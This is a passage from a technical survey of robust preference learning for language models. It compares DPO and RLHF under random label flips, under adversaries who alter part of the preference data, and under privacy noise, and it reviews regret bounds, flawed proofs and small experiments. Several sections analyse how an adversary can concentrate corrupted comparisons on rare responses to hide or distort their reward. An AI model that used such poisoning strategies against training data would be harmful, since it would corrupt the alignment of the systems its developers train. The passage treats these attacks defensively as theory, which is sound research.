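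*Provably Robust DPO* assumes that the learner knows η and suggests choosing it by cross-validation. A data collector could also mix in pairs with an obvious winner and estimate η from the fraction labeled incorrectly. With 1,000 such pairs and η = 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.013, roughly the largest underestimate that the example with sources can tolerate. This estimate also depends on people making mistakes at the same rate on ordinary pairs as on obvious ones.

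### One estimator, two published rates

The regret bound in *Provably Robust DPO* is for log-linear policies with d features, and the policy class has to contain the optimal regularized policy. The coverage assumption is that features vary in every direction under π_ref. Let κ_Π be the largest ratio, over all policies in the class and all feature directions, of the feature variance under the policy to that under π_ref. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret against the optimal regularized policy is at most

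√κ_Π × [ (1/(γβ(1 − 2η))) · √(d/n) + (d/n)^(1/4) ].

The paper's abstract gives a rate of √(d/n), but Zhou and colleagues say the paper proves only n^(−1/4). A hundredfold increase in data divides the first rate by 10 and the second by about 3.2.

Both descriptions are of the same theorem. Its proof converts an error measured on the sampled pairs into an error under π_ref by adding a small amount λ to the sample variance in every feature direction, which introduces a term of order √λ. The theorem takes λ of order √(d/n), so that term is of order (d/n)^(1/4). The paper drops the term when the sample covariance matrix is invertible, meaning that the sampled features vary in every direction. Strictly, they must vary by clearly more than the sampling error, which eventually happens as n grows on any fixed problem that satisfies the coverage assumption. If the features hardly vary in some direction,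 this can take a very large dataset, and until then only the slower (d/n)^(1/4) rate applies.

Zhou and colleagues remove the slower term by showing that λ of order d/n is enough, up to logarithmic factors. This λ is enough because sampling error is smaller in directions with less variance. If the variance in some direction is v, the error in estimating it is of order √(v/n), which is at most v/2 + 1/(2n). The variance covers the first part, so λ only has to cover the second. The regret of the same rDPO estimator then falls as 1/√n.

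As with plain DPO, the bound depends on the worst coverage in the class. A learner can avoid this by fitting a linear reward with the corrected loss and applying pessimism. For neural policies, the estimation bound in *Provably Robust DPO* contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data, even when η is known.

### Experiments with random flips

The first experiments, from 2024, used small models. *Provably Robust DPO* trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDb movie reviews with positive sentiment, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate classifier scored the sentiment. The table gives mean scores, measured for DPO after 1,000 training steps and for two-stage RLHF after reinforcement learning with a fitted reward model.

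| Labels and loss | DPO | Two-stage RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss hurt DPO but helped the reward model, which the unlimited-data analysis doesn't predict. The comparisons were also unusually easy because the experimenters had discarded pairs with similar scores.

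A second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues without adding flips, so nobody knew the true flip rate. rDPO did best with an assumed rate of 0.1, out of rates from 0.1 to 0.4. With Llama-2-7B, it raised the win rate over the initial model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. With GPT-2-large, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The comparison favors rDPO somewhat, because cDPO used the rate that worked best for rDPO.

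In a more recent test, rDPO recovered only part of the performance lost to label flips. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% means the flips did no net harm.

| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
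| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

The theory predicts a decline for a fixed dataset. At a flip rate of 30%, the data factor is 6.25, so the dataset is equivalent to at most about 3,200 clean comparisons. Memorization may also contribute, since the model trained on each comparison twice.

### Unknown and example-dependent flip rates

If the flip rate η is the same for every comparison but unknown, the learner can use a loss that doesn't require knowing it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant K, such as ℓ(m) = σ(−m). The expected loss under flips is then (1 − 2η)ℓ(m) + ηK, which has the same minimizer for every η below one half.

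The learner does not recover the size of the reward gaps. With a flexible class, these losses push every gap toward infinity, whether the better response wins 51% or 99% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues therefore prove that the fitted reward ranks responses correctly and that the resulting policy improves on π_ref, but they give no regret rate. They also allow the error rate to depend on whether the better response comes first or second, because shuffling the order averages the two rates. They mention bias toward one model's answers as a motivation, but shuffling can't remove that bias because it depends on the responses themselves.

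Example-dependent flips are harder because even unlimited labels don't determine the reward. A response that wins 60% of its noisy comparisons may have a true win rate of 60% with no flips, or 90% with a flip rate of 37.5%. The learner has to assume something about where flips occur.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the flip probability is a logistic function of response length, the model's uncertainty about the text and the reward margin. Their method, FA-DPO, alternates between fitting this function and fitting the policy with the exact likelihood. Their theory shows that the policy fit is consistent if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip model converges if the policy's preference probabilities are right. Neither result shows that alternating between the two fits works from a bad start. The likelihood also stays the same if every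 reward gap switches sign and every flip probability η becomes 1 − η.

With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO predicted 70.8% of clean preferences correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO, 53.9% for cDPO and 47.7% for rDPO. Win rates against the initial model differed less, with FA-DPO at 69.8%, DPO at 64.4%, cDPO at 67.1% and rDPO at 57.8%. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO uses, although they gave FA-DPO only the length features. They flipped every pair whose modeled flip probability exceeded 0.8, so the true flip rate was 1 on some pairs and 0 on the rest, which no single rate can correct.

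*PLC-DPO* and RW-DPO use the policy's own margins to judge individual labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) weighs three possibilities for each comparison: the label is right, the label is flipped, or the responses are tied. It then mixes the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a loss that shrinks the margin. RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues) gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which stays at 1 unless the policy clearly disagrees with the label. Neither method needs a flip rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead optimizes against the worst case among nearby preference probabilities, and argues that more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty in human preferences.

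A single label is weak evidence of whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or unflipped, even a learner who knows the true reward gap g misjudges whether it was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^g), which is 12% for a gap of 2. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of order log n, or about 10 for 20,000 comparisons. At a gap of 10, the better response loses only about once in 20,000 clean comparisons.

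They also prove that RW-DPO recovers the direction of the reward weights when rewards are linear and their gaps grow faster than log n, even if flips depend on the features. The initial DPO fit must point in nearly the right direction, and a minority of flips concentrated in one region can keep it from doing so. The theorem does not cover the settings in the language-model experiment.

In that experiment, at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, PLC-DPO had win rates against DPO of 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%, and RW-DPO had 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1%. Neither declined as flips became more common. But with no added flips, PLC-DPO still won 53.8% and RW-DPO 52.8%, so part of their advantage comes from something other than correcting the added flips, such as correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or a general regularizing effect. A regularizing effect seems likely for PLC-DPO, because at each flip rate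 the share of its total correction that fell on flipped pairs equaled the flip rate, as it would if the method had spread the correction at random. RW-DPO placed 26% to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, yet its win rates were about the same as PLC-DPO's.

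## When an adversary alters part of the dataset, responses and labels alike

A learner who knows the rate of random label flips can correct for them on average. An adversary can concentrate the same number of changes where they do the most damage, and the learner doesn't know which comparisons were changed. In the setting Mandal and colleagues study, the adversary inspects the whole dataset and may replace up to αn of the n comparisons, including the label and both responses.

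### A rare response as the target

Suppose one response has a reference probability of about 0.5%, so that 1% of comparisons are between it and an ordinary response. Ordinary responses have reward 0. The rare response has reward 2 in the good case, where it wins 88% of its comparisons, and −2 in the bad case, where it wins 12%.

An adversary who alters 0.5% of all labels can flip half of the rare response's comparisons. In the good case, the adversary only has to turn 38% of those comparisons from wins into losses to bring the win rate down to 50%. In the bad case, the adversary does the reverse. The learner sees a 50% win rate in both cases at every sample size, so its regret is at least 1 in one of them, as in the earlier indistinguishable pairs.

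The next table gives the largest reward g that the adversary can hide in this way. The minimum regret is half of it.

| Altered share of the dataset, α | Share of the rare response's comparisons | Largest hidden reward | Minimum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.25% | 25% | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.4% | 40% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.5% | 50% | no limit | no limit |

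If p is the share of comparisons that involve the rare response, the minimum regret is about 2α/p for small α. This is roughly αC∞, where C∞ (here 200) is the density-ratio bound of a policy that always gives the rare response.

This adversary only needs to change labels, unless the target response appears in fewer than αn comparisons. In that case, the power to rewrite responses matters. If a response appears in 0.1% of the pairs and α is 0.5%, the adversary can add five fake wins for every genuine comparison. It can even make a response that the reference policy never produced seem to win regularly.

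### Fitting rewards to altered data

Mandal and colleagues study a linear Markov decision process with H steps. The reward of each step and the probabilities of the next state are linear in d known features. A response is a whole trajectory, and the features of its steps are joined into one vector with norm at most √H. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for total reward. Setting H = 1 gives the single-response problem.

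The fit uses the feature difference x between the two responses in each pair. An altered pair can change the fitted reward a lot if its difference is large in a direction in which clean pairs hardly vary. The algorithm therefore first estimates the covariance of the feature differences, using a method that is accurate to within a factor of about 1 ± α log(1/α) despite the altered pairs. It then rescales the differences so that clean ones would vary equally in all directions, and removes pairs that add too much variance in any direction.

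The next step is trimmed maximum likelihood. It chooses the reward weights θ and a subset of (1 − α)n comparisons together, so as to make the labels in that subset as probable as possible. Searching over all subsets is infeasible, so the algorithm alternates between two easy steps:

1. Given θ, keep the (1 − α)n comparisons whose labels are most probable under θ.
2. Given those comparisons, refit θ by ordinary maximum likelihood.

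The algorithm stops when a round improves the log-likelihood by less than a set threshold. The subset it keeps may not be the best one, but the proof only requires that changing θ can't improve the log-likelihood much on that subset.

Trimming also affects clean data, which contains surprising labels too. The next table shows the fitted reward gap for one pair of responses when the learner trims 20 of 1,000 human comparisons.

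| True gap | Labels | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 20 wins changed to losses | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 20 losses changed to wins | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 5 | clean | 4.96 | no finite fit |
| 5 | 20 wins changed to losses | 3.58 | 4.93 |

Trimming helps most when altered labels contradict a confident prediction, as in the last row. But with clean labels and a true gap of 5, the better response loses only seven times, and trimming removes all seven losses. The fitted gap then grows until it reaches the maximum allowed by the limit on the size of θ.

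Under uniform coverage, where the feature differences vary by at least some amount ξ in every direction, this fit is the only reward estimate the learner needs. The altered comparisons can change the gradient of the log-likelihood by order α. The curvature of the log-likelihood is at least of order γξ, where γ is again the smallest slope of σ, so the error in θ is of order α/(γξ), apart from a slowly growing factor. The learner then passes the fitted reward to a corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning method, which finds a good policy for it.

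That method is Zhang and colleagues' robust least-squares value iteration. It works backward from the last step and estimates each action's long-run value with a regression that tolerates altered data. The RLHF algorithm needs it because the adversary has also altered the trajectories from which the learner infers how one state leads to the next. The method's guarantee depends on how much the features themselves vary, so Mandal and colleagues assume coverage for the sum of the two responses' features as well as for their difference.

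### A wider confidence set

If the data hardly vary in some direction, θ can be far off in that direction, and the learner needs pessimism. Mandal and colleagues keep every θ whose average log-likelihood is within

ζ = 6αH√d + 2(d/n) log(Hn/δ)

of the trimmed fit's. The second term is the usual allowance for sampling error. The first is proportional to α because each altered comparison can change the log-likelihood ratio of two reward functions only by a bounded amount, and there are at most αn of them.

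This margin can be wide. With H = 1, d = 10 and α = 1%, its first term is 0.19. If every compared pair had a true reward gap of 1, a function that rates all responses equally would fall short of the true reward by only 0.11 per comparison on clean labels. The confidence set would contain that function, so no policy would have a positive worst-case gain over π_ref.

Two thirds of the α term come from trimming. By the same lemma, a set built around the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit needs only 2αH√d, or 0.063 here, which is narrow enough to exclude the constant function. The confidence set therefore doesn't require trimming, though trimming is useful under uniform coverage.

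A margin of order α allows a function in the set to have a root-mean-square error in win probability of about √α on the data, because the shortfall in log-likelihood grows with the square of that error. An adversary can cause an error this large by controlling every comparison that involves some group of responses, if those comparisons make up a fraction α of the dataset. The fitted reward can then be wrong by a constant amount on that fraction. Converting the error from win probabilities to rewards divides it by γ, and moving from the data to the comparator multiplies it by √κ, where κ is the relative condition number.

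### Where the fourth root comes from

The learner still has to find the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over π_ref. For linear rewards, it can swap the maximization over policies with the minimization over θ, and look for the θ in the confidence set that minimizes the best policy's advantage over π_ref. This advantage is convex in θ, so the learner can minimize it by subgradient descent if it can compute subgradients.

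The robust reinforcement learning method returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but no slope. Suppose the estimate can be off by f. The learner can estimate the slope by taking two values of θ that are μ apart and dividing the difference in estimated value by μ, with an error of up to 2f/μ. A larger μ reduces this error but smooths the function more, which adds an error proportional to μ. The total error is smallest when μ is of order √f, and is then also of order √f. When only κ is bounded, f is already of order √α, so the total error is of order α^(1/4). At α = 1%, ignoring other factors, f is 0.1 and the slope error is about 0.32.

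The square root of f disappears if the method also returns the average features of its policy, because those averages are the slope. Mandal and colleagues design such a method, but it also assumes that the generalized coverage ratio ν is bounded. Let Σ be the matrix of average squares and products of the data's features. The ratio ν bounds the squared length of the vector obtained by multiplying the comparator's average features by Σ^(−1).

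The next table gives the three regret bounds for large n, without constants and logarithmic factors. L is the largest norm of a response's features, and the last column is the number of calls to the robust reinforcement learning method.

| Coverage assumption | Regret | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with parameter ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)) · (α/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δα))) | 1 |
| Relative condition number κ | H²d√(κα)/γ + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(κα)^(1/4) | H^(3/2)d⁵/α³ |
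| κ and generalized coverage ratio ν | νH²d^(3/2)√α + √(καH)·d^(1/4)/γ | 1/(αν) |

For ten features, one step and α = 1%, the middle row requires on the order of 10^11 calls, and the theorem requires about as many comparisons. With ν = 1, the bottom row requires about 100 calls.

The uniform-coverage bound is nearly linear in α, but its extra factor matters at realistic values of α. The next table compares how the rates depend on α when δ = 0.05 and all other quantities are set to 1.

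| α | α · exp(√log(1/(2δα))) | √α | α^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.0030 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

The factor exp(2L) is more serious. Since L can be as large as √H, it can reach 7.4 for one step, about 560 for ten steps and almost 500 million for 100 steps. Even with one step, ten features and the largest possible ξ (0.2), the bound falls below 1 only if the adversary alters fewer than about one comparison in 4,000.

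The √α in the bottom row can also be misleading, because ν can be much larger than κ. With a single feature whose mean square in the data is 0.01, a comparator with an average feature of 0.1 has κ of about 1 but ν = 100. With the other factors set to 1, the bound with ν is then smaller than the α^(1/4) bound only when α is below about 10^(−8). Mandal and colleagues say the two coverage assumptions are not directly comparable. For example, a comparator that splits its probability equally between features +1 and −1 in a direction without data has an infinite κ but can have a small ν, since its average feature there is zero.

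### What no algorithm can avoid

Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dHα for corrupted offline reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. Their argument is the original form of the rare-response example. If there are d state-action pairs, at least one of them makes up no more than 1/d of the data. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that pair can shift its average observed reward by dα. The learner can't tell whether the pair is better than a rival or only looks better, so it loses about dα/2 per step in one of the two cases.

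The bound holds even if the learner chooses how to collect the data, as long as it chooses before knowing the problem. The adversary only has to alter rewards, and it can do so knowing the distribution of the data but not the dataset itself. When d is at least 1/α, robustness is impossible in the worst case. In standard robust estimation of a mean, by contrast, the error need not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the learner must estimate many rewards from one dataset, which lets the adversary attack a single one of them.

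Ye and colleagues prove a related lower bound with a decision tree. The data-collecting policy picks actions uniformly, so each state in the last level receives an exponentially small share of the data. The adversary can erase a reward of roughly α times the number of last-level states at one of those states.

Under uniform coverage, the α terms in the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of H². Zhang and colleagues' upper bound is of order H³α/ξ for bounded noise. ξ is at most 1/d and is of that order for well-spread data, so the bound becomes H³dα, compared with the lower bound of Hdα. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that α/ξ is also the right rate for preferences. The rare-response example supports this, because with a feature that is 1 for the rare response and 0 otherwise, ξ equals p and the minimum regret is about 2α/ξ.

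The gap looks larger when only κ is bounded. Zhang and colleagues have an upper bound of order H²d√(κα) for numerical rewards, and they list the difference between √α and α as an open problem. If each response has a separate reward, a learner can limit its uncertainty about a response that has probability ρ in the data to about α/ρ, which is smaller than √(α/ρ) whenever ρ is above α. In their simulation with three features, the linear-model version of the α/ρ limit grew rapidly as the data's variance in one direction shrank, although the true worst-case error stayed bounded. The √α version also stayed bounded but was too large when coverage was good.

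For linear rewards, however, √(κα) is a lower bound in some cases. The following argument is not a published theorem. Suppose the reward is θφ, with a single feature φ and θ equal to either 1 or −1. In the data, 99.9% of comparisons are between responses with φ = 0, and the other 0.1% compare a response with φ = 1 to one with φ = 0. The comparator always gives a response with φ = 0.1, and its κ is about 10.

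An adversary with α = 0.1% can bring all the informative comparisons to a 50% win rate, which hides the sign of θ. If the learned policy has an average feature of m, its regret is 0.1 − m against the comparator when θ = 1, and about m against π_ref when θ = −1. At least one of these regrets is about ½√(κα) = 0.05 or more, while κα is only 0.01. The comparator depends only weakly on θ, but the adversary controls all the information about θ in the data.

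The table shows how far apart the rates are for α = 0.1%, again without other factors.

| κ | κα | √(κα) | (κα)^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It is not known whether a learner that sees only preferences must incur an error of order (κα)^(1/4) when only κ is bounded. For single responses, a lemma from Mandal and colleagues implies an error bound that scales as √α. There are no state transitions to estimate, so the learner can compute a policy's worst-case gain directly from the features and a clean sample of prompts, without estimating slopes. Its regret is then at most of order √(κα)·d^(1/4)/γ plus sampling error. The fourth root therefore comes from the method used for multi-step problems, and a better method might avoid it.

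### The dispute over the proofs

Zhou and colleagues object to two of the three bounds. They call the α^(1/4) rate suboptimal because they obtain √α with a simpler algorithm. They acknowledge that their adversary can alter only labels, which makes the problem easier.

They object that the uniform-coverage bound originally lacked a factor of 1/γ because of a reversed inequality in the proof. The proof assumed that the log-likelihood's curvature was at least ¼ for every comparison, but this curvature is the slope of σ, which is at most ¼. At a reward gap of 5, the slope is 0.0066, so the data constrain the fitted reward about 38 times more weakly than the proof assumed.

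The missing factor reflects regret that no learner can avoid. Suppose a common response has reward 5.5 and the rare response from the first example has reward either 5 or 6, while its ordinary opponents have reward 0. The rare response's two possible win rates differ by only about 0.4 percentage points. By altering that share of its comparisons, or one in 24,000 across the whole dataset, the adversary can make a reward of 6 look like 5. Any learner then has regret of at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. If the rare response and its opponents had nearly equal rewards, altering the same number of labels would shift its apparent reward by only about 0.017.

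Mandal and colleagues corrected the inequality in their July 1, 2026 version. The curvature in the proof is now at least of order exp(−2L), so the regret bound has a factor of exp(2L), but the α^(1/4) rate is unchanged. The summary table at the start of the paper still omits this factor, and the paper doesn't cite Zhou and colleagues.

The correction is also incomplete. The new proof assumes that L bounds the reward gap θ·x, but L bounds only the features, and the norm of θ can be as large as √(Hd). Elsewhere, the paper bounds the same product by H√d. Using that bound here would replace exp(2L) with exp(2H√d). For one step and ten features, the factor would rise from 7.4 to about 560.

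The proofs of the other two bounds have a separate problem, which Zhou and colleagues don't mention. The descent produces an averaged θ that nearly minimizes the best policy's advantage over π_ref, and the algorithm returns the best policy for this θ. Contrary to the proof, this policy need not be close to the pessimistic one. Suppose π_ref always gives response B with reward 0, and the confidence set allows any reward between −1 and 1 for response A. The pessimistic policy chooses B. A reward of 0.001 for A makes the best policy's advantage 0.001, close to the minimum of 0. But the best policy for that reward always gives A, whose true reward may be −1. The error comes from taking the minimum of a sum to be at most the sum of the two minimums, which is false in general.

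A standard result about two-player games suggests a repair. The algorithm can return a randomly chosen policy from those it computed during the descent, instead of the best policy for the averaged reward. If the reinforcement learning method gives accurate average features for each policy, this random choice has nearly the best worst-case gain, and the √α rate still holds. The repair doesn't directly apply to the α^(1/4) algorithm, because its estimated slopes need not match the features of any policy it computed. For single responses, neither problem affects the √α bound, since the learner can solve the pessimistic problem directly.

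Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in preliminary simulations with a grid world, and they leave language models to future work.

### Several agents, and more features than data

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several agents with different rewards. Each comparison has one label per agent, and the adversary may alter a fraction α of the comparisons. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The *Nash gap*, which replaces regret, is the sum of how much each agent could gain by such a change.

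The next table shows how the gap depends on α for m agents when the dataset is large.

| Goal | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Uniform | m · α^(1−o(1)) |
| Nash equilibrium | An equilibrium and every change by a single agent | m√α |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | The same | m√α |

The exponent 1 − o(1) means nearly linear dependence, as in the single-agent case. Computing the first two solutions is intractable; the uniform-coverage algorithm, for example, evaluates every joint policy. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to compute. It lets a mediator draw a joint plan at random and requires only that no agent gain by rejecting the mediator's advice before seeing it. The algorithm for this equilibrium runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

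The method behind the bottom row of the single-agent table has no counterpart for games, so Nika and colleagues obtain their slopes differently. At a true equilibrium, the gap is close to its minimum under every reward function in the confidence set, up to the error in the fitted rewards. They can therefore use the slope at that equilibrium in place of the slope at the policy the algorithm has found, and they estimate it from the dataset's average feature differences. This approach doesn't remove the fourth root for a single agent under a bounded κ, because every policy then counts as a change by a single agent, so the data would have to cover all policies, not just the comparator.

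The factor of d in the lower bound is another problem for large models, which may have more features than there are comparisons. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies numerical rewards when only s of the d features matter and the learner doesn't know which. If the data cover the optimal policy, its regret bound is of order H³√(sκα), with s in place of d.

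They show that the usual form of pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each action's value separately, can give useless bounds here. Because the relevant features are unknown, this allowance has to be too large. Their algorithm instead evaluates a whole policy pessimistically and then improves it.

The √α rate requires a regression method that searches over subsets of features, which is computationally intractable in general. The polynomial-time alternative has a squared prediction error of order √α instead of α, so its error is of order α^(1/4). The slower rate here comes from the limits of efficient regression under weak coverage.

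## When only the labels are corrupted: sharper bounds, privacy noise and trimmed DPO

When an adversary can change only the labels, the features stay reliable, so the learner doesn't have to repair them before trusting a fit, as it must when responses can be rewritten. Ordinary maximum likelihood already limits the effect of the corruption. Zhou and colleagues prove this for linear rewards and an adversary who inspects the dataset and then changes up to αn labels. Their analysis covers both RLHF and DPO because the two methods solve the same estimation problem in the linear case.

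### One logistic regression for both methods

Let x be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. With a linear reward and Bradley-Terry labels, the first response wins with probability σ(θ·x). This is logistic regression with an unknown weight vector θ.

DPO with log-linear policies has the same form. If the optimal regularized policy has weights θ_π and the reference policy has weights θ_ref, the first response wins with probability σ(β(θ_π − θ_ref)·x). The learner estimates β(θ_π − θ_ref), divides it by β and adds θ_ref to get the policy's weights. A bound on the logistic regression error therefore gives a regret bound for either method.

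The estimator uses the rDPO correction for a known flip rate η. Without added random flips, η = 0 and the estimator is plain maximum likelihood, with no step for detecting altered labels.

An example with one feature shows how large the error can get. Suppose the two responses differ in this feature in only a share p of the comparisons, and always by 1. An adversary who uses the whole budget on those comparisons shifts their win rate by α/p, which shifts the fitted weight by up to about α/(γp). The root-mean-square error over the whole dataset is √p times that weight shift, or up to about α/(γ√p). Using the whole budget this way requires p to be at least α, so the worst case is p = α, where the error is about √α/γ.

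Both rates appear in the regret bounds. The table gives the part of each bound that remains with unlimited data, up to constants. As before, ξ is the smallest variation of the feature differences across all directions (here ξ = p), and κ_Π is the worst relative condition number in the policy class. R is the largest reward the DPO policies can express.

| Method | Lasting regret | What the data must cover |
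|---|---|---|
| Greedy RLHF | α/(γξ) | Every feature direction |
| Pessimistic RLHF | √(dκ) · √α/γ | The comparator |
| DPO | (R/β) · √κ_Π · √α/γ | Every policy in the class |

The greedy bound is twice the error in the weights, because every response's feature vector has length at most 1. The pessimistic bound multiplies the error on the data by a coverage factor, and the √d in this bound seems unnecessary. The proof uses d as an upper bound on the squared length of the comparator's average feature difference, rescaled by the second moments of the differences. That squared length is never more than 1, so a factor of √κ is enough.

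For α = 1% and κ = 1, the pessimistic bound without the √d factor is 0.1, ignoring γ. With ten features, ξ is at most 0.1, and at that value the greedy bound is also 0.1. If the data vary ten times less in some direction, the greedy bound rises to 1, while the pessimistic bound need not change.

In the DPO bound, halving β doubles the lasting term, because the same error in the fitted reward moves a weakly regularized policy further.

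### Privacy noise before or after the corruption

A person's preference between two answers about money, health or politics can be sensitive. Randomized response protects it by flipping each label with a known probability η. One reported label can then shift anyone's log-odds about the true preference by at most log((1 − η)/η). This limit is called the *privacy level*, and a lower level means more privacy.

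These flips cause no lasting regret by themselves, but they change how much harm an adversary can do. The harm depends on whether the adversary corrupts the labels before or after the randomization.

Suppose 1,000 people compare two responses, 600 prefer the first, and η = 0.25. The learner corrects an observed win rate q to (q − 0.25)/0.5. An adversary changes 50 labels in favor of the second response.

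1. If the adversary acts before randomization, 550 labels favor the first response. Randomized response turns 55% into 52.5% on average, and the correction turns that back into 55%. The error is 5 percentage points.
2. If the adversary acts afterward, randomized response first turns 60% into 55%. The adversary lowers this to 50%, and the correction leaves it at 50%. The error is 10 points, and the two responses look equally good.

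Randomization halves the effect of an early change, and the correction then doubles it back to its original size. The correction also doubles the effect of a late change, which was never halved. In general, late corruption shifts the estimated win rate c = 1/(1 − 2η) times as much as early corruption. The next table shows the error when an adversary changes 2% of the labels for one pair.

| Privacy level | Flip rate η | Error if corruption comes first | Error if corruption comes last |
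|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2 points | 8.2 points |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 2 points | 40 points |

In the regret bounds of Zhou and colleagues, corrupting the labels after randomized response rather than before it multiplies by c every term that doesn't vanish with more data. The estimator is the same for either order, so the learner doesn't have to know which one applies. If corruption happens at both stages, the two terms add. Zhou and colleagues believe the factor c is unavoidable when the data cover every direction, because randomized response brings the label distributions of any two rewards closer together by exactly this factor, so an adversary needs fewer changes to make them look alike.

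They suspect that √c would be enough for the √α bounds, but leave the question open. A short argument, not from their paper, supports this. Let R be the largest reward gap the class allows, so the fitted and true gaps differ by at most 2R on any pair. Changing one label after randomization changes the difference between the losses of the fitted and true rewards by at most 2Rc, so changing αn labels alters the average difference by at most 2Rcα. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, the lasting root-mean-square error is at most 2√(Rcα/γ).

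This bound grows as √c and contains 1/√γ instead of 1/γ. For R = 3 and α = 0.1%, it is 0.52 without privacy noise and 1.04 at a privacy level of 0.5. The original argument, with its constant written out, gives 1.4 and 5.7 respectively.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same effect of order in a small language model. They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 comparisons between a cautious and a risky personal finance choice, with the cautious one labeled as better. They fine-tuned GPT2-large on the cautious answers and trained it further with rDPO. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model then compared the resulting models' answers with those of the model that had only been fine-tuned. The table gives average win rates and standard deviations over five runs with 10% of the labels corrupted.

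| Privacy level | Corruption first | Corruption last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The differences go in the predicted direction, but the first is smaller than the spread between runs. The experiment also set randomly chosen labels to the wrong answer rather than targeting particular ones, so the order of corruption and privacy noise mattered only through the total share of wrong labels. Under the experiment's rules, that share works out to about 32% against 34% at privacy level 1, and 40% against 44% at level 0.5.

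With privacy noise alone, rDPO beat DPO by 65.8% to 60.4% at level 0.5 and by 59.0% to 55.4% at level 0.1. Deliberately flipping about 27% of the clean labels and then training with rDPO also did better than training with DPO on the clean labels. Zhou and colleagues compare this to label smoothing and plan to test it on a larger dataset.

### A bounded loss for neural policies

The linear bounds don't cover neural networks. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to general policy classes by changing the loss in χPO, the chi-squared version of DPO. The method converts the policy's implied reward gap into a win probability p and minimizes the squared error (p − z)², or Brier score, where z is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. With privacy noise, it also rescales the labels by c.

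Squared error limits the damage one altered label can do to the fit, because the error of a prediction can't exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic loss has no limit. If a policy gives the labeled winner a 1% chance, the logarithmic loss is 4.6 and the squared error is 0.98. At 0.01%, the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2 and the squared error hardly changes.

For a class of N policies and a suitably chosen β, the regret against a comparator π is at most a constant times

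e^(2R_max) · (V/R_max) · √C^π · [c·√(log N/n) + √α]

if the corruption comes before the randomization. If it comes afterward, √(cα) replaces √α. Here R_max is the largest reward, and V limits the reward gaps that any policy in the class can imply. As in χPO, only the comparator's coverage matters, and the class has to contain the optimal regularized policy. The first factor is large for wide reward ranges, at 7.4 for R_max = 1 and about 22,000 for R_max = 5.

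If α = 0 and the flip rate is known, this regret vanishes as 1/√n, unlike the earlier rDPO bound for neural policies.

The adversary here is weaker than in the linear analysis because it can't concentrate its changes on a rare response. Each label independently has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution, a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In the earlier example, an adversary who could choose which 0.5% of all labels to change completely hid a rare response's reward of 2. Under Huber's model with α = 0.5%, that response's win rate falls by less than half a percentage point, and its apparent reward drops from 2 to about 1.96.

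The √α in the bound therefore looks too loose for this adversary, and Zhou and colleagues say they expect to replace it with α. In the example, every win probability shifts by at most α, so a least-squares fit should also have error of order α.

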